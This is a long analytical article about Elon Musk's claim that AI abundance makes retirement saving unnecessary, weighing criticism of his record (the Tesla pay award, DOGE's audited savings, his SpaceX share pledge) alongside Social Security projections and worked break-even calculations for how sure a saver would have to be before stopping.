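The foreign press was less uniformly hostile than Futurism, but PCWPlus mocked the advice. Its writer compared Musk's attitude to that of technology enthusiasts who happily smoke because they believe AI will soon cure cancer, and added that Musk himself still doesn't smoke and keeps adding to his savings. The writer told readers to look at what Musk does rather than what he says, citing his fight for his Tesla pay and his work cutting government costs.

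The smoking comparison illustrates the risk well. If the cure comes late, a smoker cannot go back and quit at 30, and a worker who stopped saving at 30 cannot easily make up the missed years. The comparison is unfair in one way, since cigarettes harm people whatever happens later, while money not saved at least pays for something now.

Pavithran, writing for Gulf News, mostly relayed Musk's view and did not mention his fortune. She ends by telling readers that his comments are no reason to stop saving. VnExpress also mainly relayed the claim, but included the *Forbes* figure and the two complaints for contrast.

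### Whether the charge counts against the prediction

The charge of hypocrisy fails as an argument against the forecast, because whether savings will be worthless in 2040 depends on what machines can do by then and who gets the output, not on Musk's wealth. Musk can hold on to his money and still be right that other people will not need theirs, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about cigarettes.

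Musk may also not be going against his own advice. Households save to pay the rent when wages stop. Musk does not have that worry, and he holds most of his fortune as shares in companies he runs. If he sold them all, he would lose control of those companies, which he presumably does not want while he thinks they are building the future.

One weakness of this defence is that many people with pensions also own company shares through funds, and shares may be the asset to own if Musk is right about AI. Value Research, an Indian investment research firm, made this argument against one of his earlier remarks and concluded that a small saver should keep buying shares every month. Musk has more or less followed that advice himself, on a larger scale than anyone else, while telling other people they don't need to save.

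Musk's own dates strengthen the charge. He told *The Economist* that money won't matter in 2036 but that people will need it until then. If he means it, he has reason to give his money away before then, because a thousand dollars would greatly help someone who loses a job in 2028 but would help no one in 2036.

Musk could reply that money left in his companies brings abundance closer, and so helps more people than handing it out would. He probably believes this. But he could give up many of his SpaceX shares and still control the company. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, reported that he owns roughly 45 percent of SpaceX and controls about 82 percent of the votes, because some shares carry ten votes each.

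The charge has more force as a reason to distrust the advice. When a financial adviser puts her own pension into a fund, clients can tell that she believes in it, because she will lose money if she is wrong. But Musk would be comfortable in old age whether he saved or not, so nobody can tell from his finances how sure he is. Soares, who stopped paying into his retirement account because he expects AI to kill everyone, will have less to live on in old age if he is wrong. That is good evidence that he is sincere, though it doesn't make him right. Musk also sells AI and robots, and his shares are worth more if investors believe in the abundance he describes.

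### A SpaceX share for every child

The line under Dellinger's headline at Gizmodo reads, "You could start handing out your cash any day, man." Musk had promised a giveaway ten days before the October post. On 18 October the AI company Anthropic announced a public benefit fund that would hold 5 percent of the company's shares, and Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public" instead. Just before 4 a.m. New York time the next day, he wrote that he would give one of his SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" in 2027, and that this would be "the first of many". Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*, noted that he did not explain who counted as a kid.

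The gift was worth about $10.5 billion, based on about 72 million people under 18 and a share price of $146.03. *Billionaire Elon Musk says he'll give every kid in America shares* (Burleigh, 2026) put this at 1.5 percent of Musk's SpaceX shares. ABC News' *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026) put it at about 1.2 percent of his wealth. A family with a net worth of $200,000 would match that percentage by giving away $2,400.

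Burleigh also calculated that if Musk gave away everything, each person in the United States would get about $2,636, not much more than one average monthly pension cheque. So even if Musk did all that his critics asked, most people would still need to save. If the money went only to the roughly 36 million Americans below the official poverty line, each would get about $25,000.

According to InternetUA, Landymore doubted that Musk would keep the promise because Musk does not always follow through on his grand announcements. Fortune (2024) gave grounds for this doubt, listing a broken pledge to fix the contaminated water in Flint, Michigan, and a $6 billion donation to fight hunger that he never made.

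This promise has got further than those did. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* that Musk doubled it on 25 November to two shares for each child. The second share comes from SpaceX, which will issue about 70 million new shares and put one in each active Trump account, slightly reducing every existing shareholder's stake. Musk's personal gift is still one share per child. It was worth about $8.9 billion, less than in October, because the share price had fallen to $127.44. As the largest shareholder, he also bears nearly half the cost of the company's gift, so his total contribution is about $13 billion.

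The next day, Thanksgiving, he said he would give every child another share each year. At that rate, his current holding would last more than 60 years.

The gift seems inconsistent with the October post. Lin reported that families generally cannot sell donated shares for five years, or until the account's childhood phase ends if that is sooner. Musk is therefore giving children a form of long-term saving, in the same accounts he called needless in December 2025. A child born this year will be ten in 2036, and if money has stopped mattering by then, two shares of SpaceX will be of little use.

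Perhaps Musk thinks that cash will lose its purpose but ownership will not, which would reconcile the two. His post was about saving money, and he called shares "stakes in the future economy". That position would be sensible and close to what Value Research recommends. But in January he told people not to save for retirement at all, and he made no exception for shares.

By 7 December the shares had not arrived. CBS News' *SpaceX shares could reach kids' Trump Accounts in about a week* quoted Musk as hoping to distribute the first ones "within a week or so". The News International's *Elon Musk promises free SpaceX shares for children through Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that he announced this on Sunday 6 December, two days before the end of a 180-day ban on share sales that followed SpaceX's stock market debut. He says he will hand over his own shares when a longer restriction on them ends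 in June 2027.

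## Gizmodo's case from Musk's record, 30 October

On 30 October AJ Dellinger of Gizmodo asked, "Does Elon Musk act like someone who believes abundance is coming?" Dellinger plainly thought not, because Musk had fought in court for a Tesla pay award now worth $139 billion and in 2025 had led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which set out to cut federal spending and the national debt. Someone who expects money to lose its meaning within ten years has little reason to care about a pay award or government debt and spending.

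Dellinger considered two kinder explanations. Musk might have learned only through DOGE that cuts would not solve the debt, or he might not have felt sure about abundance until he saw AI speed up. Dellinger then offered a harsher one, that ordinary people are "not real" to Musk, who knows that if the forecast fails, he will be fine while they grow old in poverty.

This argument goes further than the charge of hypocrisy, because it is about whether Musk believes his own forecast. It depends on facts and figures, several of which are less simple than Dellinger made them sound.

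### The Tesla pay award

Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*, a law firm's summary of the case, describes the 2018 award as a set of options, or rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Musk could earn options on 1 percent of Tesla's shares each time the company met one of 12 sets of targets for its market value and business results. Tesla had met all 12 by early 2023.

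A shareholder sued, arguing that Musk had used his influence over Tesla's board to get the award, and a Delaware court cancelled it. The state's Supreme Court restored it on 19 December 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025), the judges held that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy because Musk had already done six years of work for it and a court could not give him that time back. They did not decide whether the award was fair.

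Dellinger wrote that Musk went to court to "secure" the money, but the shareholder brought the case and Musk was defending an award he already had. This correction doesn't help Musk much, because he could have let the lower court's ruling stand, and he told Ray Dalio that there would be "no need to save money" two days before he won.

The $139 billion figure is plausible. Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, a note from another law firm, put the award at more than $100 billion after the ruling. The $56 billion in the web address of the Reuters story Dellinger linked to is an older valuation. An option's value moves with the share price. If Musk can buy a share for $20, his option is worth $180 when the share trades at $200 and $380 at $400.

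The pay award is a poor test of Musk's beliefs because it would look much the same whatever they were. He already had hundreds of billions of dollars, so another $139 billion would not change how he lives, with or without abundance, and he must have wanted it for some other reason.

Control is the obvious possible motive for Musk's court fight, because options on about 12 percent of Tesla could bring him many more votes. Control could also explain why he keeps the shares he already holds. Pride would explain the fight too, since a judge had taken away something he thought he had earned. But the award offered both money and votes, so nobody can tell from the court case which he wanted.

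### What DOGE saved

Musk's work for DOGE is a better test, because he could have spent that time on AI instead of cutting spending. It took less time than Dellinger wrote, though. Dellinger described Musk as leading DOGE for most of the first year of Trump's second term, but Stan (2026) reported in *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* that Musk formally spent four months in the White House.

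The economist Paul Krugman has recalled that Musk arrived promising to find trillions of dollars of waste. Dellinger wrote that DOGE did not reduce waste at all, and linked to a news story about an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal spending for Congress. The audit, GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), is damning, but it does not conclude that DOGE failed to reduce any waste.

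DOGE listed its savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. In July 2026 the page claimed $110 billion from cancelled contracts, grants and leases, and DOGE's total with other categories was $215 billion. GAO tried to match the contracts and grants to government databases:

| | Savings DOGE claimed | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | $61.0 billion | Agencies had not terminated contracts that made up $27.4 billion of this |
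| Grants | $49.2 billion | DOGE gave too little information to check the method behind 96% of this |
| Leases | $0.113 billion | The listed leases added up to less than half of this |

Some of the $27.4 billion may still be real, because an agency can shrink a contract without ending it. But DOGE's formula was a poor guide to savings, because it took the most that the government might ever spend on a contract and subtracted what it had committed so far. That is like cancelling a credit card with a $10,000 limit and a $2,000 balance and claiming to have saved $8,000, which is true only if you were going to spend that $8,000.

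GAO also examined 21 contracts in detail. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings on one of them, for computer support at more than 700 military medical sites, although the Pentagon had persuaded it not to make any cut. It claimed more than $28 million on another, but the Air Force later gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract for the same work. Agencies had freed $77.8 million across all 21 contracts, while DOGE had claimed $5.7 billion on just two of them. The sample was too small to represent the whole list, and some cuts to future spending may still save more. DOGE also missed some savings, such as about $50 million left over from a Covid testing contract.

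DOGE saved some money, but probably far less than it claimed. The auditors could not say how much, partly because DOGE did not answer their questions.

### The national debt

Dellinger was right that the debt has gone up since DOGE began. It was above $38 trillion in December 2025 and reached $40.05 trillion on 18 August 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The increase alone doesn't prove DOGE failed, because the debt grows whenever the government spends more than it collects, and it might have grown faster without the cuts.

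More important, DOGE's savings are small relative to the deficit. Huxiu's *马斯克：美债问题只能靠AI和机器人解决* (2026) ("Musk: only AI and robots can solve the US debt problem") cites the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of a $1.9 trillion deficit for the 2026 fiscal year, which is about $5.2 billion of borrowing a day. DOGE's $110 billion, if all real, would cover three weeks of that borrowing, and the larger claim of $215 billion would cover six.

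DOGE could not have closed the gap by cancelling contracts, grants and leases. According to GAO, the government committed $2.04 trillion to all of them in fiscal 2025. To save $1.9 trillion, DOGE would have had to cancel about 93 cents of every dollar, including grants for healthcare and schools.

In an October interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, Musk said that only AI and robots would solve the debt and that the country could not "save our way there". Dellinger quoted the remark against him and asked why Musk had spent months trying to cut the debt if he thinks it will take care of itself once superintelligence arrives.

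Two podcast hosts had asked Musk almost the same question in February. Fortune (2026) reported his answer that he had been concerned about waste and fraud. This is consistent, since a person can dislike waste without thinking the country's future depends on ending it. But it is hard to reconcile with the promise to save trillions, and many of the staff cuts removed employees whom agencies then had to rehire.

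In the same conversation, Musk gave a better answer, saying that the US needs enough time to build the machines and "not go bankrupt before then". Lange (2026), in *"Without AI and Robots, We're Totally Screwed," Elon Musk Warns*, related the remark to the government's interest costs, which roughly doubled from $476 billion in fiscal 2022 to $970 billion in fiscal 2025. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds has also risen, from just under 4 percent in late February to 5.24 percent on 1 October.

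This is probably the best reply to Dellinger. Someone who expects a large inheritance in ten years still has to pay the rent until then, and may cut back in the meantime. The reply's weakness is that DOGE's $110 billion, if real, would pay the interest on the debt for only about six weeks. Musk could have worked this out in January 2025, when the size of the deficit was public.

### Whether Musk changed his mind

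The weaker of Dellinger's two kinder explanations is that Musk needed to see AI speed up first. This is hard to reconcile with what he was saying before and during DOGE. He was already talking about a universal high income in 2023. After Tesla's shareholders voted for his pay award again in 2024, he told them that humanoid robots might one day bring in about $1 trillion of profit a year, according to The Standard's *Musk primes Tesla faithfuls for Optimus*. In March 2025, midway through his time at DOGE, he told Tesla's staff about plans to produce "legions" of the robots, Fortune (2025) reported.

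The other explanation fits well. Musk seems to have believed in robots all along and changed his mind about budget cuts. By 1 December 2025 he was saying that only AI and robotics could solve the debt, as Pringle (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the 'insanely high' debt crisis*. He repeated the claim in February and again to Isaacson, and also told Isaacson that he should have gone back to working on AI sooner, according to Stan.

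He said it again at Tesla's annual meeting in Austin on 3 December 2026, and the Russian press reported it the next day. Kommersant reported that he put the annual deficit at $2 trillion, said that interest now costs more than defence and intelligence, and wanted to speed up the arrival of abundance. According to the Russian news site Life.ru, he said that superintelligent software combined with robots was "probably" the only way out, which is a little softer than what he told Isaacson.

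Musk has repeated the same view for a year, which suggests that he means it. But if he changed his mind, he was badly wrong in early 2025 about how much waste he could find, and he was just as confident then as he is now about abundance. A saver who accepts this explanation has less reason to doubt that he is sincere, but more reason to doubt his forecasts.

### Whether robots could solve the debt

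Another part of Musk's forecast poses a problem for his view of the debt, though Dellinger did not raise it. Pringle reported that Musk expects AI to cause "significant deflation", but the government owes a fixed number of dollars, and falling prices would make each of those dollars harder to earn.

In the textbook relation behind Musk's defence of the cheques, the economy's yearly income in dollars, P × Q, equals M × V. The burden of a debt D is therefore:

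D / (P × Q) = D / (M × V)

If robots make output eleven times as large while the amount of money and the speed at which it circulates stay the same, prices fall to one eleventh. The economy's income in dollars does not change, and neither does the burden of a $40 trillion debt. The debt would still be easier to deal with, because the government would pay less for what it buys and a much richer population could bear higher taxes. But plentiful goods would not make the debt disappear unless the government also let the money supply grow, as Musk proposed in April and July.

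Lange listed three more conditions. The economy must grow faster than the interest rate on the debt, the gains must reach the people and companies that pay tax, and new spending must not use up the extra revenue. Huxiu doubted that the tax condition would be met, because AI may shift income from wages to the owners of capital, where it is harder for governments to tax. The spending condition is especially awkward for Musk, because he expects the same machines to pay for both the debt and a universal high income, which would be the largest new spending programme in history.

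### Jobs lost and lives lost

Dellinger's gravest claims are about the people DOGE harmed. He gave three figures, and they are very different kinds of number.

Dellinger took the figure of about 300,000 lost jobs, a rounded count, from a press release by the National Federation of Federal Employees, a union of government workers. An employer can easily count departures from its payroll, but "cost about 300,000 people their jobs" is too simple because not everyone who left was fired. Early in 2025 the government offered its employees months of pay if they agreed to resign, and some accepted, though often because they feared losing their jobs anyway.

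The estimate of 780,000 deaths comes from a model. Dellinger linked to Impact Counter, an online dashboard, and attributed most of the deaths to cuts in health programmes. Researchers estimate how many people lost a treatment and how much more likely they are to die without it. They cannot count the deaths individually, because a death certificate does not record that a patient would have lived if a clinic had stayed open.

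Suppose a programme treats 10,000 people for a disease that kills 2 percent of patients a year with treatment and 10 percent without it. If the programme closes for a year, the model gives 800 extra deaths, or 400 if half of the patients find treatment elsewhere. Assumptions like this can leave the total uncertain by hundreds of thousands, even when nobody doubts that many people died.

The figure of up to 14 million deaths by 2030 is a projection, and most of those deaths have not happened. It depends on the cuts lasting and on how much of the lost money other governments and charities replace. It presumably includes people who have already died, so adding it to the 780,000 would count them twice.

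Dellinger attributed all of this to Musk's "chainsaw approach". Krugman also holds Musk more or less personally responsible for destroying USAID, the American aid agency, and pointed out that Musk boasted of feeding it "to the wood chipper". On paper, the decisions belonged to Trump, who signed the orders that set up DOGE and called for a review of foreign aid, and to the agency heads, who were responsible for carrying out those orders with DOGE's teams.

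Musk was in the White House for most of the damage and was proud of it. By April 2025, while he was still there, DOGE had already listed 92 percent of the grants it would ever report as cancelled, according to GAO. He is less responsible for what happens in 2029, since Trump and Congress have had every chance to restore the money since he left, and a later government could still do so.

These deaths also bear on what Musk believes. If he expected abundance by the mid-2030s, the money he saved on aid would soon have been trivial, and patients only had to survive another ten years to get free medicine. Someone who firmly believed that would have had especially strong reason to keep the clinics open. Musk may have thought that much of the aid was wasted or never reached patients, but he would have needed to be very sure of it.

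### What his conduct shows about his beliefs

Behaviour is evidence about a belief only if people who hold the belief would behave differently from people who don't. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the behaviour if he believes) / (chance if he doesn't)

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that Musk firmly expected abundance in early 2025. If he had a 90 percent chance of fighting for the Tesla award whether or not he expected abundance, the fraction is 1 and the reader's estimate stays at 50 percent. For DOGE, the reader might guess that a firm believer had a 30 percent chance of taking on the work and a doubter had a 60 percent chance. The odds that Musk was a firm believer then fall to one to two, or about 33 percent.

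The result depends heavily on the guesses. A reader who accepts that Musk wanted to keep the country solvent until the robots arrived might guess five in ten for a believer, and the probability that Musk is sincere then falls only to about 45 percent. DOGE is therefore evidence against his sincerity, but not enough to settle the question.

Tesla's investment in factories, however, suggests that Musk expects its humanoid robots to work. At the December meeting he said that Tesla had started making them in Fremont, California, on a line designed to produce a million a year, and was building a larger factory in Austin, according to ifeng's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) ("Understand Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting in one article").

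But the factories are better evidence that Musk believes in robots than in the end of money. He expects robots to bring in about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue in the long run, so he apparently expects customers to keep paying. His commercial interest in the prediction was plain in the invitation to that meeting, *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026), in which Tesla asked shareholders to re-elect him to the board.

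A more telling test would be a promise that costs Musk money only if he is wrong. He could sign a contract to top up the pensions of people who stop saving on his advice, payable in 2040 if they still need money by then. If he is as sure as he sounds, he should expect to pay almost nothing.

All of this is about Musk's state of mind and, like the charge of hypocrisy, is little help in judging whether the forecast is true. His beliefs are some evidence for it, because he runs an AI company and sees things that outsiders don't, so anyone who accepted the forecast on his word now has reason to trust it somewhat less. This doesn't affect the arguments of people such as Vinod Khosla, who expects much the same from the technology.

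### Who is left with the risk

Most of these objections do not undermine Dellinger's conclusion, because the part that matters to savers does not depend on what Musk believes. If the forecast fails, people who stopped saving will suffer and Musk will not, whether he was lying, was sincerely optimistic or had never thought about it. The claim that he does not care whether his readers live or die is a guess about his character and is unnecessary to the argument.

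Dellinger ended with the wider charge that "giants of industry" like Musk had already made it harder to save by ending private pensions, weakening unions and holding down wages. For the claims about unions and wages, he linked to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement. Employers' decisions are only part of that history, which also involves tax law, foreign competition and new technology. Musk can hardly be held responsible for all of it, since American companies began moving away from traditional pensions when he was still at school.

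The point about pensions helps explain why the October post made people angry. Under a traditional pension, the employer promises a fixed monthly sum for life and has to find the money if investments do badly. With a personal retirement account, workers get only what they put in plus what it earns. Someone with a traditional pension could have stopped saving on the side and still had an income at 70. Many younger workers have only the account, and Musk was telling them not to bother adding to it.

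## Why financial experts still advise saving, November

Financial advisers had been responding to Musk for ten months before his October post, and much of the advice that reached readers in November was older than the post. On 2 November, *IBTimes UK* cited seven financial and technology experts and reported that specialists doubted whether households would benefit equally from AI. The seven were probably the people *Business Insider* had questioned after Musk's earlier statements, in which case none of them was responding to the October post.

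The advice still applied, because Musk's claim had barely changed since January. Most advisers argued that stopping was the greater risk, since someone who saves money they turn out not to need has given up some spending, while someone who wrongly stops saving will be poor in old age. This is a good reason to keep saving but a weaker reason to save as much as before, and on that point Musk has more of a case than the advisers allowed.

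### What the advisers said, and when

Also on 2 November, La Nouvelle Tribune, a news site in Benin, published *Retraite : Elon Musk dit d’arrêter d’épargner* ("Retirement: Elon Musk says to stop saving"; Noude, 2026), which gave three American advisers' reasons for saving. They were answering Musk's January remark on the *Moonshots* podcast and had spoken to the journalist Kerry Hannon, whose column appeared on Yahoo Finance on 5 May.

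Conor Kelly, an adviser at Prime Capital Financial, admires Musk but thought planning for a world without money was a big gamble. His argument is hard for Musk to dismiss because it accepts Musk's premise of abundance. Like Saylor, Kelly argued that some things would stay scarce, and he expected abundance to make property more valuable.

Dan Galli, a financial planner in Massachusetts, recalled that the futuristic promises of his childhood had only partly come true in sixty years. This is weak evidence about whether AI will work, since some technologies do arrive, but better evidence about how far to trust predicted dates.

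Pam Krueger, who founded a service that matches people with advisers, accepted that AI was already lowering some costs. She asked why, if she believed Musk, she shouldn't empty her 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, and spend it now. She answered that she is not Elon Musk and neither are her readers. Hannon seems to have felt the same way. In what appears to be her column, on the website of Kelly's firm, Prime Financial, the writer declines to "toss my retirement planning overboard" on the advice of someone so rich.

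Other experts had replied within weeks of the podcast. On 15 January Christopher Walsh, founder of the New Zealand personal finance site MoneyHub, said that "no one is going to underwrite or provide for your retirement other than you", according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2026). New Zealand pays a pension to nearly everyone over 65, whether or not they have saved, so his claim is wrong if taken literally. But the pension is a modest universal income for the old, and New Zealanders who want to live well still save on top of it.

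Allison Schrager, a Bloomberg columnist, is an AI optimist who has backed her view by owning shares in an index fund. In a column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) carried on 27 January, she wrote that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics. She ended by calling saving a hedge against an uncertain future and said people would need to save "even if the best possible future materializes". Her claim holds for a milder future in which AI makes workers more productive, as earlier inventions did. It does not hold for the future Musk promised on the podcast, because a pension would have no use if everyone could have whatever they wanted for nothing.

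Olivia Mitchell, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies pensions, called Musk's advice risky and potentially damaging to people's finances. The Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement Strategy* (2026) summarised her view on 10 February.

Many of these experts earn their living from savers, so they would be unlikely to agree with Musk whatever the evidence. But readers can check their reasoning without having to trust them.

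### What Americans have to retire on

An American who stopped saving would have to rely mainly on Social Security, the federal pension system, which pays retirement and survivors' benefits to about 62 million people. Its retirement fund has paid out more than it has taken in since 2021. The reserves fell by $200 billion last year, to $2.34 trillion. According to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), they will run out in the last quarter of 2032.

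Payments would continue after that point, with incoming taxes covering 78 percent of benefits due, falling to 62 percent by 2100. If the initial cut applied to today's average cheque of $2,095 a month, it would leave about $1,634, or $1,431 after the standard Medicare premium.

News reports often give a later date, 2034, and a smaller cut, to 83 percent. Those figures combine the retirement fund with the healthier disability fund, but merging the two would require a change in the law. The full *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, dated 9 June, also makes clear that the retirement fund runs out only if Congress does nothing. Congress will probably act, as it did in 1983 when the fund was close to running short. But it may raise taxes or cut benefits for some people, so today's workers can't count on the full amount.

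Musk told *The Economist* that money would stop mattering in 2036, which is later than the 2032 date. Even if he is exactly right, retired people could face more than three years of smaller cheques first.

AI could also bring the date forward. Payroll taxes on wages supply about 91 percent of the retirement fund's income. If machines replaced enough people to reduce taxable wages by a tenth, the fund would lose about $113 billion a year. A loss that size would have widened last year's gap from $200 billion to $313 billion. Unless Congress found another source of money, Social Security would be less able to pay benefits just as more people came to depend on them. If AI raised wages instead, the fund's income would rise.

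Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, signed the trustees' message to the public about these shortfalls. On 27 July, about seven weeks after the full report came out, he told Fox News that he agreed with Musk that AI would make retirement saving unnecessary. *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026), in the left-leaning American outlet Raw Story, quoted him calling Musk "so far ahead of the curve". Anyone who believes Bessent's television remark should regard the report's warnings about the rest of the century as pointless, though he may see the report as a legal duty to project current trends.

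Private savings would fill only a small part of the gap for most families. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, about 54 percent of American families had a retirement account, with a median balance of about $87,000. A retired couple who withdrew 4 percent of that each year, a common rule of thumb, would get about $290 a month.

Many people also lack emergency savings, a problem the October post did not address. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited another Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of adults had saved enough to cover three months of expenses, down from 59 percent in 2021. Fewer than half said their savings could cover a bill of $2,000 or more.

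Boston College researchers found that 83 percent of people still face unexpected costs after they retire, mostly for home repairs and health, according to the housing news site HousingWire. These costs average about $6,000 a year, nearly a quarter of the average annual Social Security benefit. Only 58 percent of retirees have enough cash to cover a year of these costs.

### Why the two mistakes are unequal

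RNZ's January report made the case for saving this way: "If it turns out better than you expected, yay." If it doesn't, the saver is still all right. Value Research's *How to save for Musk's utopia* calls saving unnecessarily "a bit embarrassing" and failing to save when the money is needed "ruinous". The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* says that not saving is safe only if abundance arrives "exactly when and how Musk expects it to".

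Savers can also change their minds more easily. A woman who has $300,000 saved at 55 and sees that robots are making everything cheap can start spending it, though she may owe a tax penalty for withdrawing some of it early. People who have saved too little may have only a few working years left to make up a shortfall by the time they know what rent and care will cost, Varghese noted.

Still, some advisers talked as if people lose almost nothing by saving money they turn out not to need. That is true for someone on a high salary, but a couple with young children and a tight budget may give up holidays, a second bedroom or time at home for thirty years. If Musk is right, those sacrifices will have been unnecessary. The unequal losses are a reason to save only if the couple are likely enough to need the money to justify what they give up.

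### How sure a saver would have to be

An illustrative calculation, which does not come from any of the advisers, shows how large that chance has to be. A 37-year-old worker spends $50,000 a year and plans to retire at 67. Without savings, the worker would have $20,000 a year in retirement, close to the average Social Security benefit after the projected cut. Savings earn 5 percent a year above inflation, roughly the return on global shares over the past century, so a dollar saved today grows to 1.05³⁰ = $4.32 by retirement. If abundance arrives, the savings are worth nothing.

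An extra dollar matters more to someone who has less to spend. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's spending. A dollar is then 2.5 times as valuable to someone spending $20,000 as to someone spending $50,000. The worker also cares as much about life at 67 as about life now.

If abundance fails, the value of the first dollar saved, compared with spending it today, is:

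4.32 × (50,000 / 20,000) = 10.8

If p is the probability that abundance makes savings worthless, the dollar is worth saving as long as (1 − p) × 10.8 is more than 1. The break-even probability, the point at which saving stops making sense, is therefore:

p = 1 − 1 / 10.8 ≈ 0.91

Saving nothing would make sense for the worker only if they were about 91 percent sure that savings will be worthless. To reach that figure, each of the four steps in Musk's reasoning would have to be nearly 98 percent likely, given the ones before it.

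The result depends on the return and the worker's patience. In the table, impatience of 2 percent means the worker gives each year about 2 percent less weight than the year before, so life at 67 counts about 55 percent as much as life today.

| Return above inflation | Impatience | Value of the first dollar saved if abundance fails | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 10.8 | 91% |
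| 5% | 2% | 6.0 | 83% |
| 3% | none | 6.1 | 84% |
| 3% | 2% | 3.4 | 70% |
| 0% | none | 2.5 | 60% |
| 0% | 2% | 1.4 | 28% |

The last row best supports Musk's advice. It shows that a slightly impatient person whose savings only keep up with inflation should stop saving if they think the chance of abundance is at least 28 percent. If Musk was talking about keeping cash in a bank for thirty years, his advice was better than the critics recognised. But most long-term savers in the United States hold shares and bonds through a pension account.

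If an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar the patient worker saves at 5 percent, the break-even probability rises to about 94 percent. With a pension of $40,000 a year instead of $20,000, the same worker should stop saving at a probability of about 81 percent.

The probability that savings will be useless also includes the chance that AI kills everyone, because nobody would be alive to use them. Someone who put that chance at 55 percent, and the chance of abundance if it didn't happen at 80 percent, would conclude that savings had a 91 percent chance of being useless. Soares could therefore have a coherent reason to stop saving even though he doesn't share Musk's optimism.

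### The best case for saving less

The break-even probability applies only to the first dollar saved. Someone who should save something might still be saving too much, and Musk's view has support in economics on that point.

People generally prefer a steady standard of living to being poor in one decade and rich in the next. A medical student borrows against a doctor's salary for this reason, and anyone who expects to be much richer at 67 has less reason to go without at 37. In the example, the patient worker should save until spending in the two periods reaches this ratio:

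spending later / spending now = (1 − p) × 4.32

If the worker is certain that abundance will fail, they should spend 4.32 times as much at age 67 as at age 37. If they give abundance a 50 percent chance, the ratio halves to 2.16.

With a 5 percent return and 2 percent impatience, the worker should save about $14,800 of the $50,000 if there is no chance of abundance, $7,200 if the chance is 50 percent and only $800 if it is 80 percent. These sums are too high for a real household, because the example assumes one year of work for each year of retirement, and most people work for many more years than they are retired. But real households should also save less as the chance of abundance rises. Musk would have had a good argument if he had written that people who expect abundance should save less, but calling saving "pointless" requires near certainty that abundance will come.

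Advisers rarely discussed this middle position. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that money will be useless in thirty years, but saves as if there were no chance, is giving up too much now. This reasoning applies only to the chance that savings become worthless, not merely the chance that AI becomes very powerful.

Economists have studied what would happen if everyone thought this way. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, started from the fact that savers lend their money, directly or through a bank, to people who want to spend it now. If most people expected to be far richer soon, fewer would lend and more would borrow, and interest rates would have to rise until enough people agreed to wait. In the simplest version, with logarithmic utility:

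interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth in spending

A patient person who expects their spending to grow by 2 percent a year will lend at about 2 percent above inflation. If they expect 20 percent growth, they will want about 20 percent.

People would also save less if they expected AI to kill them, since they would rather spend what they have. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, a 2023 working paper by Chow and colleagues, develops this argument. By its reasoning, Musk's optimism and Soares's pessimism would both reduce saving.

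Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objected that "economic growth" can mean different things. The kind of growth affects how much people need to save. People would need less money later if AI mostly made today's groceries and phones cheaper, but they would want more if it produced an expensive treatment that added twenty healthy years to life, because they would have to pay for both the treatment and the extra years. Musk predicts better medicine for everyone, but savers would also need to know that it will be cheap.

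A household may also end up worse off even if goods get cheaper. Varghese gives the example of a worker in the United Arab Emirates whose monthly bills fall by 100 dirhams because of AI, but whose monthly pay falls by 400 because they get fewer shifts. He also asks which country would pay a universal high income to someone who works in the Emirates and retires abroad. The question matters to millions of migrant workers, and Musk has not answered it.

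Varghese says it could make sense to save less once housing or care becomes cheaper and stays that way, or once people have a dependable new source of income. Savers can observe these changes, but not the arrival of superintelligence in some future year. If Musk turns out to be right, people who wait for these changes will have saved more than they needed to.

### Owning part of the machines

Value Research argues that Musk's premise is a reason to save. If robots do most of the work and wages shrink as a result, most people will need shares to claim part of the output. The writer, who discloses that he runs a business advising people on saving and investing, calls a monthly investment plan the way "an ordinary person buys their small share of the robots".

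Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, compared this view with one much closer to Musk's in a mathematical model. Households in the model know that AI may one day replace all human labour, but not when. Once it does, productivity grows by 30 percent a year, and each household receives some of the AI's labour in place of its wages. The amount depends on its wealth on the day the AI arrives:

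AI labour received ∝ (own wealth / average wealth)^λ

The number λ sets how much a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had given each one a robot that earned the household's old wage. If λ is 1, households get AI labour in proportion to their wealth, so one with twice the average wealth gets twice the average amount, and one with no wealth gets none.

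When λ is 0, saving collapses because people expect to be rich whatever they do. They consume more than the economy produces and run down its capital for the first 5 to 12 years. When λ is 1, they start by saving about 80 percent of output, because being poor when the AI arrives would permanently leave them with a small share. The same forecast of powerful AI can therefore justify almost no saving or an extraordinary amount, depending on who gets the machines' output.

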